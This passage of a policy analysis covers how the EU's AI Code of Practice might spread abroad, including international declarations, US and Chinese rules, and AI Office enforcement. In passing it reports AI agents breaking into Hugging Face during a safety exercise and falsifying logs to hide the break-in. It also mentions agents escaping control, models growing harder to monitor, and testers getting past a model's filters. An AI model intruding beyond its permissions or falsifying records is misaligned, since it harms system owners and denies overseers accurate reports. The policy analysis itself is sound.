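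The appeal is weak because it calls for "mandatory" testing but addresses the demand to companies, which can't impose it on their competitors. The signatory countries could require testing at home, but none of the six non-EU signatories in Schwab and colleagues' survey of middle powers yet has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed when it was launched.

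Its sponsors also preferred different venues for the institution. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage, Finnish President Alexander Stubb favoured a UN body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. He was open to other forms so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its link to the UN. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take it up, because those groups are more focused.

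### Canada's board and the Paris declaration

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a different model a few days earlier. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he called for a global "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg. His model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to monitor the world's financial system and make recommendations. These have no legal force, so the board relies on members' commitments and reviews of one another.

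Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* quotes him as saying the board would evaluate models before release to see whether they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. This goes beyond Carney's analogy with the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't inspect individual banks. To test models, the board would need either laboratories and access to unreleased systems, or national institutes willing to do the work.

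The board would also need rules for its tests, and the Code's requirements on time, access and outside evaluators are an obvious starting point. However, Canadian ministers have compared the board to a financial institution and have not linked it to the Code. The board also remains a proposal. *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (Global News, 2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called it urgent but didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether governments had confirmed it. When asked in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and research funding (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

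France produced a text sooner, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a remote meeting held by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish report, lists the signatories announced by the Canadian prime minister's office: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have also signed the Code. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* includes Japan among the supporters, but the list from the prime minister's office doesn't.

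Participants promised to work on a common approach to evaluating models and managing risk, and to warn one another about serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, which signed the Code, and Meta, which didn't, did not take part.

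The most useful promise for exporting the Code is a public repository of risk assessments, without sensitive details, in a standard format that allows comparison between models. This goes further than the Code in one respect, because the Code requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If the AI Office used the same format for those summaries, a signatory could prepare one document for both. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the list of participants included no official EU representative, which may also be a practical obstacle.

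### The Commission's diplomacy

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, argued for global rules throughout the autumn. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that in early September she noted that EU law makes companies assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but that this requirement doesn't apply worldwide. On 29 September she told a Brussels conference that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American opposition, while applying its own rules. The Armenian outlet mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026) reports that she also called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations.

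The Commission renewed the effort in November, after the American midterm elections. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders and are likely to recur. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global governance with the new Congress, but expected it to take time.

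In these reported statements, the Commissioners ask for an agreement on safety but do not propose the Code as its text. Not presenting the proposal as European may be sensible diplomacy, but it would make a later agreement on independent testing poor evidence of the Code's influence.

In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, asked EU leaders both to enforce the Code fully and to support Canada's board. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report, because the Code's strictest duties depend on the providers' own declarations. A global board that relied on those declarations would have the same problem.

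### Spread by experiment

Ben Crum's argument in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* gives reason to expect this mixture of overlapping texts. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's idea of experimentalist governance, in which regulators learn from one another's rules. It applies where several jurisdictions face the same problem, none of them is in charge, and nobody is sure what works. The rules may converge over time, or stay different where local conditions differ. Crum treats experimentalism and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum, so a little market pressure would not refute his argument.

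He gives three reasons for placing AI towards the experimentalist end. Its risks are more uncertain than those privacy law addressed. Companies benefit from regulation because it helps customers trust their products. And the AI market may not end up dominated by a few giants, unlike much of the internet economy. The last reason applies better to AI applications than to frontier models, which only a handful of companies train.

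The statement from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris was an early sign in favour of his view. It echoed many of the AI Act's concerns without citing the Act as a main source. China and all EU member states supported it, while the United States and Britain declined to sign. Later events also fit his view. American states wrote their own laws, which in places went further than the Code. Libnanews reports that after the November meeting in Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

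Crum's positive claim has less support so far. Several governments are trying different things at once, but experimentalism also requires them to compare results and revise their rules. The joint tests are an example of this process, because institutes ran the same exercise, found flaws in their methods and designed the next one. It is much harder to find a government that changed a legal duty because another country's version had worked better. Governments have little evidence on which to base such a change, because Model Reports are confidential and Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028.

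### The drafting process as an export

Chatham House argues that the process of drafting the Code is valuable whatever happens to its contents, because the chairs gave future decision-makers a "playbook" for making democratic decisions about AI, with mistakes to avoid as well as methods to copy. Prović argues that independent chairs can hear from a wide range of people and still write a coherent text, whereas standards bodies usually allow limited public input and may charge fees that exclude smaller groups. She also warns of tokenism, where organisers invite participants whose views make no difference.

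The process was much faster than European standard-setting, and most of the large developers signed the resulting code. But Chatham House records complaints that American companies had privileged access, and that the pace and technical difficulty kept others out. Equal participation would have been hard anyway with 1,000 participants, since giving each of them five minutes to speak about a draft would have taken 83 hours.

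The EU has used the same method for its code on marking AI-generated content. No other government seems to have copied the method. In California, the independent experts only advised, and legislators wrote the law.

The method may not work well outside the EU. Developers attended the workshops because the AI Act was about to bind them, and the chairs could overrule objections because the Commission would judge the final text. An international body has neither advantage, and governments rarely let outsiders draft their obligations. They might let independent chairs write a common testing protocol, which is a smaller and more technical job. Chatham House also makes a modest proposal, that the AI Office and the chairs should publish what they learned about crowded consultations, closed meetings and lobbying, and share it with the OECD and the network of institutes.

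### From voluntary texts to binding rules

Critics see little point in more declarations. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, said of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal that a world agreement takes years to negotiate and companies can carry on in the meantime. He wants governments to enforce the European rules and hacking laws that already exist.

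Spielkamp is right about the order of priorities for the EU, which has a law to enforce, but his advice is less useful to Kenya or Canada, which have no such law for frontier models. For them, the best reply to the critics is that a voluntary text can become the basis for a binding one, as has happened in banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has no legal authority, but its standards on bank capital became law in the EU and many other places because members wrote them into their own rules.

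The Code is an example from AI of a voluntary international text leading to rules with legal backing. Less than two years passed between the Hiroshima text and the Code, which is backed by Article 55. This depended on a legislature that had already decided to regulate, and on drafters who replaced general promises with deadlines and testing conditions. Most of the international texts of 2026 are still too general to be used this way. For example, "independent evaluation" could mean six weeks with an unfiltered model or an afternoon with the public version.

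Shared tests are closer to being usable in law. If the network of institutes agreed on how many attempts a model should get at each simulated intrusion, the AI Office could treat that as the state-of-the-art method that Article 55 requires and expect Halden to follow it, without any change to the Act. Korea could put the same protocol in its guidelines, and Japan could add it to the check sheets for companies that sell AI to the government. The EU would then be adopting a method from abroad at the same time as other countries.

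Voluntary measures can end up replacing binding ones. A government can sign a declaration instead of passing a law, and a company can cite its public questionnaire answers to argue against an audit that a legislator proposes. Canada introduced a voluntary code in 2023 and three years later had still not passed a statute to follow it. A declaration could reduce this risk by setting a date for its signatories to report what they have put into law or into contracts with suppliers.

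## Objections from Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal or the Paris Call, yet companies in these two countries train most of the leading models. Both governments also have powers over those companies that foreign regulators lack.

### What a home government can reach

The AI Office influences companies mainly through access to the European market, which works best once a company has a product to sell. The Code also asks signatories to control risks during development and internal use, but if a model exists only on a company's servers in California, the Office has to depend heavily on what the company tells it.

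Such models can already do damage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to hide the break-in. OpenAI ran the exercise itself, so no customer was involved.

American authorities could send investigators to an AI developer's offices or, if a statute allowed it, stop a training run. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

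Washington can even influence AI training in China, because Chinese developers want American chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

So far, neither government has done much with its position to make training safer. American federal law places no general safety duty on frontier developers, and China's main rules on generative AI exempt models that companies haven't offered to the public.

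### Three American objections

The Trump administration's most familiar objection is that regulation slows innovation. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In September 2026 he was still praising cooperation with companies rather than regulation, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

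This argument is about safety as well as money. If careful American developers lose weeks to foreign paperwork, a less careful competitor may overtake them, and the people who defend computer networks will wait longer for better tools. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes Republicans making a similar case against state laws, which they say would give China an advantage.

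The Code probably slows launches only modestly, because a company can do much of its other launch work during the 20 business days the Code suggests for most evaluations. But legal uncertainty can also delay a launch.

American officials also complain that European rules fall more heavily on American companies. Most developers with models above the EU's compute threshold are American, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, that would be 15% of its European revenue.

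The threshold doesn't depend on nationality, and France's Mistral AI has signed the same Code. Like the EU rules, California's law applies mainly to American companies because they train the largest models. The complaint is stronger when American companies are compared with Chinese ones. An American company with European offices and customers has a lot to lose by disobeying the AI Office, while a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights and has no European business has very little to lose. This is a better argument for enforcing the rules against everyone than for exempting American companies.

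A third objection is about national control. A Model Report describes a model's dangerous abilities and the company's plans for the next six months. If the US military also uses the model, an American official could reasonably worry about a foreign agency holding the report, since anyone who stole it would learn what the model can do and how the company protects it.

The Code partly addresses this objection by allowing redactions that national security law requires, so Washington could pass a law to keep particular details in the United States. The AI Office's power to order a model withdrawn also covers only the European market. Letting European officials inspect the most sensitive results at the company's premises, instead of sending them copies, would reduce the remaining risk. The objection has little force against an American state or federal agency adopting the Code's practices, because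 the information would then stay in the United States.

### Trade threats and refusals

President Trump has repeatedly threatened to retaliate against European digital rules. In a February 2025 memorandum, he told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines, and the accompanying fact sheet named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That August, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, his trade office listed European companies, including Mistral AI, that could face fees or restrictions.

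These threats were not aimed specifically at the Code. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that emergency economic powers do not authorise tariffs, which removed Trump's quickest way to carry out the threats. He can still use other trade laws, including one that allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair practices. The threats may do more to discourage other countries from copying the Code than to change it in Europe, because a small country has much less to bargain with than the EU.

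The administration has also rejected international rules. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

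### Attempts to override state laws

Within the United States, the administration wants Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Republicans first proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. They then shortened it to five years and limited it to states seeking federal broadband grants (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). The Senate still voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the measure from a budget bill. An attempt to add similar language to that year's defence bill also failed.

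Trump then acted without Congress, threatening in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The Justice Department also has a task force to challenge such laws in court. In its proposed national framework, the White House (2026) again asked Congress for preemption. Congress has not passed it, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand unless a court overturns them.

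Washington has a reasonable case for a single national law, since three state reporting systems create duplicate work. The case is much weaker while there is no federal safety law, because a moratorium would remove the state duties that most resemble the Code without replacing them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Accord is one page long and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

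The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. The accord has four layers: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

| | The Code's Safety and Security chapter | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four specified risks and a search for others | Areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
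| When a model needs stronger safeguards | Tiers set by the company, with a safety margin | Not specified |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators test the model, with some exceptions | An auditor or evaluator checks whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Board | A board committee is one way to comply | An independent board committee |
| Evidence for the government | Unredacted Framework and Model Report | None |
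| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | The company fixes the problem but need not report it |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | None in the text |

If Halden signed the Accord, it would have to hire someone to check whether H2's filters worked. It wouldn't have to report how many simulated intrusions H2 had completed, or add filters if the number was too high. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories are supposed to develop standards together, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns could raise antitrust concerns. Rules supervised by a public authority would carry less of that risk.

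The Accord still changes the American position. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted independent evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", but the president has now endorsed them. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has also promised to accept an outside auditor.

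The companies agreed on deadlines when they met officials on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the main ones. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held its first board committee meeting.

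Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and consider audit standards important. This is probably the best chance for the Code's testing rules to spread, because companies that have signed both documents have good reason to want an evaluator whose work is accepted in Brussels and Washington.

In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up another voluntary federal measure, a system for the government to examine frontier models before release. These examinations are closer to the Code's evaluations than the Accord's audits are, but companies can decline to take part.

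### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December, they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Federal law hasn't changed, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.

So far, lawmakers have changed what they ask for and propose. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that senior House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety and misalignment incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The Democrats can't yet compel an answer, but from January they will control committees that can issue subpoenas. Unlike the Code's deadlines, the 48-hour deadline covers misalignment incidents that harm no one.

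Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, whose main sponsor is a Republican. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose and audit AI systems' work on building new models. The original bill included incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, so either version would bring American law closer to the Code.

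Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from NIST and independent audits before release. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will join the House.

Passing any of this will be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which leaves the Democrats 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Trump's executive orders and the Justice Department task force also remain in place after the election.

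The result makes broad preemption much less likely, because Democrats mostly see federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. A compromise is still possible. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), thought before the election that Congress might accept preemption limited to safety testing. That kind of preemption could matter most for exporting the Code. A strong federal testing rule would spread similar practices to all fifty states, while a weak one could replace state laws on frontier models and leave other state AI laws in place.

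### What Beijing objects to

Beijing's public objections to foreign AI governance are mostly about who makes the rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and called for a larger role for the United Nations and developing countries. Okolo and Raji raise much the same objection on behalf of poorer countries. China can also object that the United States and its allies restrict its access to chips.

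The EU can reply that the Code applies only to companies that choose to enter its market and sign. That reply works for the European market, but it is much weaker if the EU wants the Code to become a global standard. China would then have good reason to expect a part in revising it. The EU and China are closer on the Code's content than this dispute suggests.

### China's two risk frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025, two months after the Code. China's national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but it indicates which risks officials expect future standards to address.

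The framework covers more than the four severe risks specified in the Code, ranging from flawed training data to effects on employment. It includes most of those four: help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies itself, acquires resources and escapes human control. It grades risks by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. Because these grades depend partly on use, they resemble the AI Act's high-risk category as much as the Code's tiers. The framework doesn't prescribe tests for deciding whether a particular frontier model has become too dangerous.

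The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is much closer to the Code. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published it in July 2025, the same month as the Code. They wrote it as a model for developers' own policies, and it has no legal force. Its steps are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating the risks, reducing them and governing the process.

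Its thresholds pair a red line, which marks an outcome the developer must not allow, with a yellow line, which gives early warning that a model is approaching that outcome. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go into routine use. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment. Yellow lines serve part of the purpose of the Code's safety margin, because they require action before a model reaches the level the developer considers intolerable.

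Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the method to a range of recent models and published the results in a technical report that July. It tested seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the lab couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current danger, but they show that a Chinese institution could run an assessment much like the one the Code requires.

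Halden's tier 2 resembles the yellow zone in this scheme, since it allows release with stronger safeguards. The two systems also share a weakness, because developers largely set the thresholds themselves.

### China's binding rules

China's binding rules address different dangers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. It must also prevent illegal content, including challenges to the political system.

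In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 specified how to test these services, and a national standard now includes much of the method. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that it should answer.

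These are the fixed pass marks that the Code lacks, but most of them concern what a chatbot says, so a model could pass the Chinese test and still be able to hack into a power station's systems. In Halden's second round of tests, specialists got past the filters in 8 of 200 attempts, so the filters stopped 96%. That is just above the Chinese figure, but the two aren't comparable because the specialists were trying to defeat the filters, while the Chinese test mainly puts prepared questions to the model.

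| | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Rules on generative services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | No | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
| Risks | Broad, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Mainly illegal or harmful content |
| Thresholds | Grades based on use, capability and scale | Yellow and red lines | Fixed pass rates |
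| Evaluation | General advice | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Question banks |
| Does a regulator receive results? | No set procedure | No | Yes, through assessment and filing |

China therefore has a voluntary document that includes tests for frontier risks, and an authority that can demand results under a separate set of rules. Officials could connect the two by adding tests for cyberattack or weapons risks to the filing process. China would then have something like the Code's Model Report, and its rules would not need to mention Europe.

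### Chinese providers and open weights

No Chinese provider appears on the Commission's list of signatories. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments on matters such as red teaming and transparency. Like Meta, Chinese companies must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU.

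The EU's rules are harder to enforce when a developer releases a model's weights publicly, as many leading Chinese developers do and as Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI have done. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU. But a developer that earns nothing in Europe has little reason to comply, and an order to withdraw the model doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

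Suppose Halden published H2's weights. It could still do all its testing beforehand and write the same Framework and Model Report. Outside evaluators would have an easier job because they could examine the model without Halden's permission. After release, however, the filters, identity checks and account suspensions would be as useless as if someone had stolen the weights, and Halden might learn of an attack only from the news.

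The Code relies on a responsible provider throughout a model's life, but for an open-weight model, the decision to release is effectively the last chance to apply many of the Code's measures. A regulator can still supervise the companies that host or use the model, though this won't stop a criminal who runs a copy on private hardware. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will scrutinise American companies that host Chinese open-weight models.

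A company that hasn't signed the Code can also loosen signatories' duties by releasing a model openly. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is weaker than one that anyone can download. If a Chinese developer openly released a model stronger than H2, Halden would no longer have to protect H2's weights. The exemption makes sense, since there is little point in guarding the weaker model.

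### What the US-China dialogue covers

Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. But they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was scheduled for November, according to the White House fact sheet reported in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

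On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

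Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the less specific Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation on security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The AI Act does not cover military use, so the Code has no counterpart to this part of the talks.

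Incident reporting is the Code's most useful contribution to the dialogue. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. China's cybersecurity reporting rules, in force since November 2025, provide a partial basis for the first step. They require network operators to report more serious incidents within hours, but they weren't written for harmful behavior by AI models.

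The United States has a bigger gap in its reporting rules. If an H2 agent escaped Halden's control and endangered patients in a Shenzhen hospital, California's law would require Halden to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But no general federal rule would require Halden to tell the officials who run the channel, so those officials might first hear about the attack from Beijing.

Washington and Beijing could borrow the Code's incident categories, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure or theft of model weights, without adopting its reporting deadlines, since two days is too long to wait when an agent is still spreading. They could also compare views on how long testers should have with a model and how many attempts it should get at each task. They are very unlikely to exchange Model Reports or let each other's evaluators use models without safeguards, because either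 would help a rival. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

### Practices that each government already accepts

Washington accepts more of the Code's practices than its opposition to European regulation suggests, although it makes them voluntary. Beijing already requires testing and filing before some public launches, but mostly to control content.

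| Practice in the Code | American federal equivalent | Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary government review under the June 2026 order | Mandatory security assessment for many public services |
| Outside evaluation | "Independent external auditor or evaluator" in the Accord | Outside assessors may test a service, but the provider can also do it |
| Risk tiers and a safety margin | None | Yellow and red lines, in a voluntary framework |
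| Board oversight | Independent board committee in the Accord | No specific equivalent for frontier risk |
| Reports to a regulator | None required by the Accord | Filing with the authorities |
| Incident reports | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act | General cybersecurity reporting rules |

An American official who wanted to strengthen the Accord could start by asking what level of capability should trigger extra safeguards, while a Chinese official could start with the content of the filing, which a regulator already receives.

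## Enforcement in Europe and the Code's standing abroad

Officials outside the EU who are considering borrowing from the Code will want to know whether it reduces risk in Europe, and at what cost. Companies watch how the AI Office treats those that break the rules.

The earlier comparison of one standard with two assumed that Halden complies in Europe. A company that cared only about money would comply there if

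C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the Commission punishes a breach, and F is the cost of the punishment. Suppose Halden has worldwide revenue of €2 billion and would spend €3 million on compliance. The highest fine is 3% of revenue, or €60 million, so Halden would comply only if it saw more than a 5% chance of paying that much. Losing the European market might cost it €400 million in sales, in which case a chance of 0.75% would be enough.

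Real companies also care about safety and their reputation. But if p looks close to zero, Halden has little reason to do the extra work in Europe and even less to do it in Canada or Brazil.

### The AI Office's powers

Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on informal talks with providers about compliance since 2025, and that it will use formal powers where talks fail. The table lists those powers in order of severity.

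| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and explanations by a deadline | Letters in August, further questions in November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do it | None announced |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk | None announced |
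| Market restriction (Article 93) | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Under Article 93, an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern, so the Office can't issue one on the basis of an unsatisfactory letter alone. Before issuing an order, it can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can then make the provider's promises binding.

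Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. Halden's figures are consistent with his view.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of letters. In one set, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.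 It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He did not announce that the Commission would use these powers.

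On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second, more specific set of questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen in Lisbon, says the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies have changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

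Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked a full picture. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for the Code, because its incident deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved.

No formal decision has followed. Some news outlets called the requests an investigation, but in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible later step. Four months is not long for a case like this. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years from opening its first case, against X, to fining the company in December 2025.

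The civil society groups that backed Canada's proposed board in their open letter want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Any published decision would help foreign regulators more than further letters would. Even if the Commission cleared a company, its reasons would show what testing the AI Office considers adequate.

### Staff and priorities

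*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an August report in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, says the whole Office has about 145. It cites researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that around 35 of them work on the most capable models, and says this work would probably require more than 150 people. Hiring is slow, largely because EU pay scales can't match private salaries in AI.

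That is about one person for each of the 33 models Prović expected the compute threshold to cover in 2025. Carefully reading one Model Report, including its test samples and security claims, could take several specialists weeks.

Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, whose lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. People who work for or with a provider can send anonymous tips through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a hospital that only uses a chatbot would need another way to report a concern about them.

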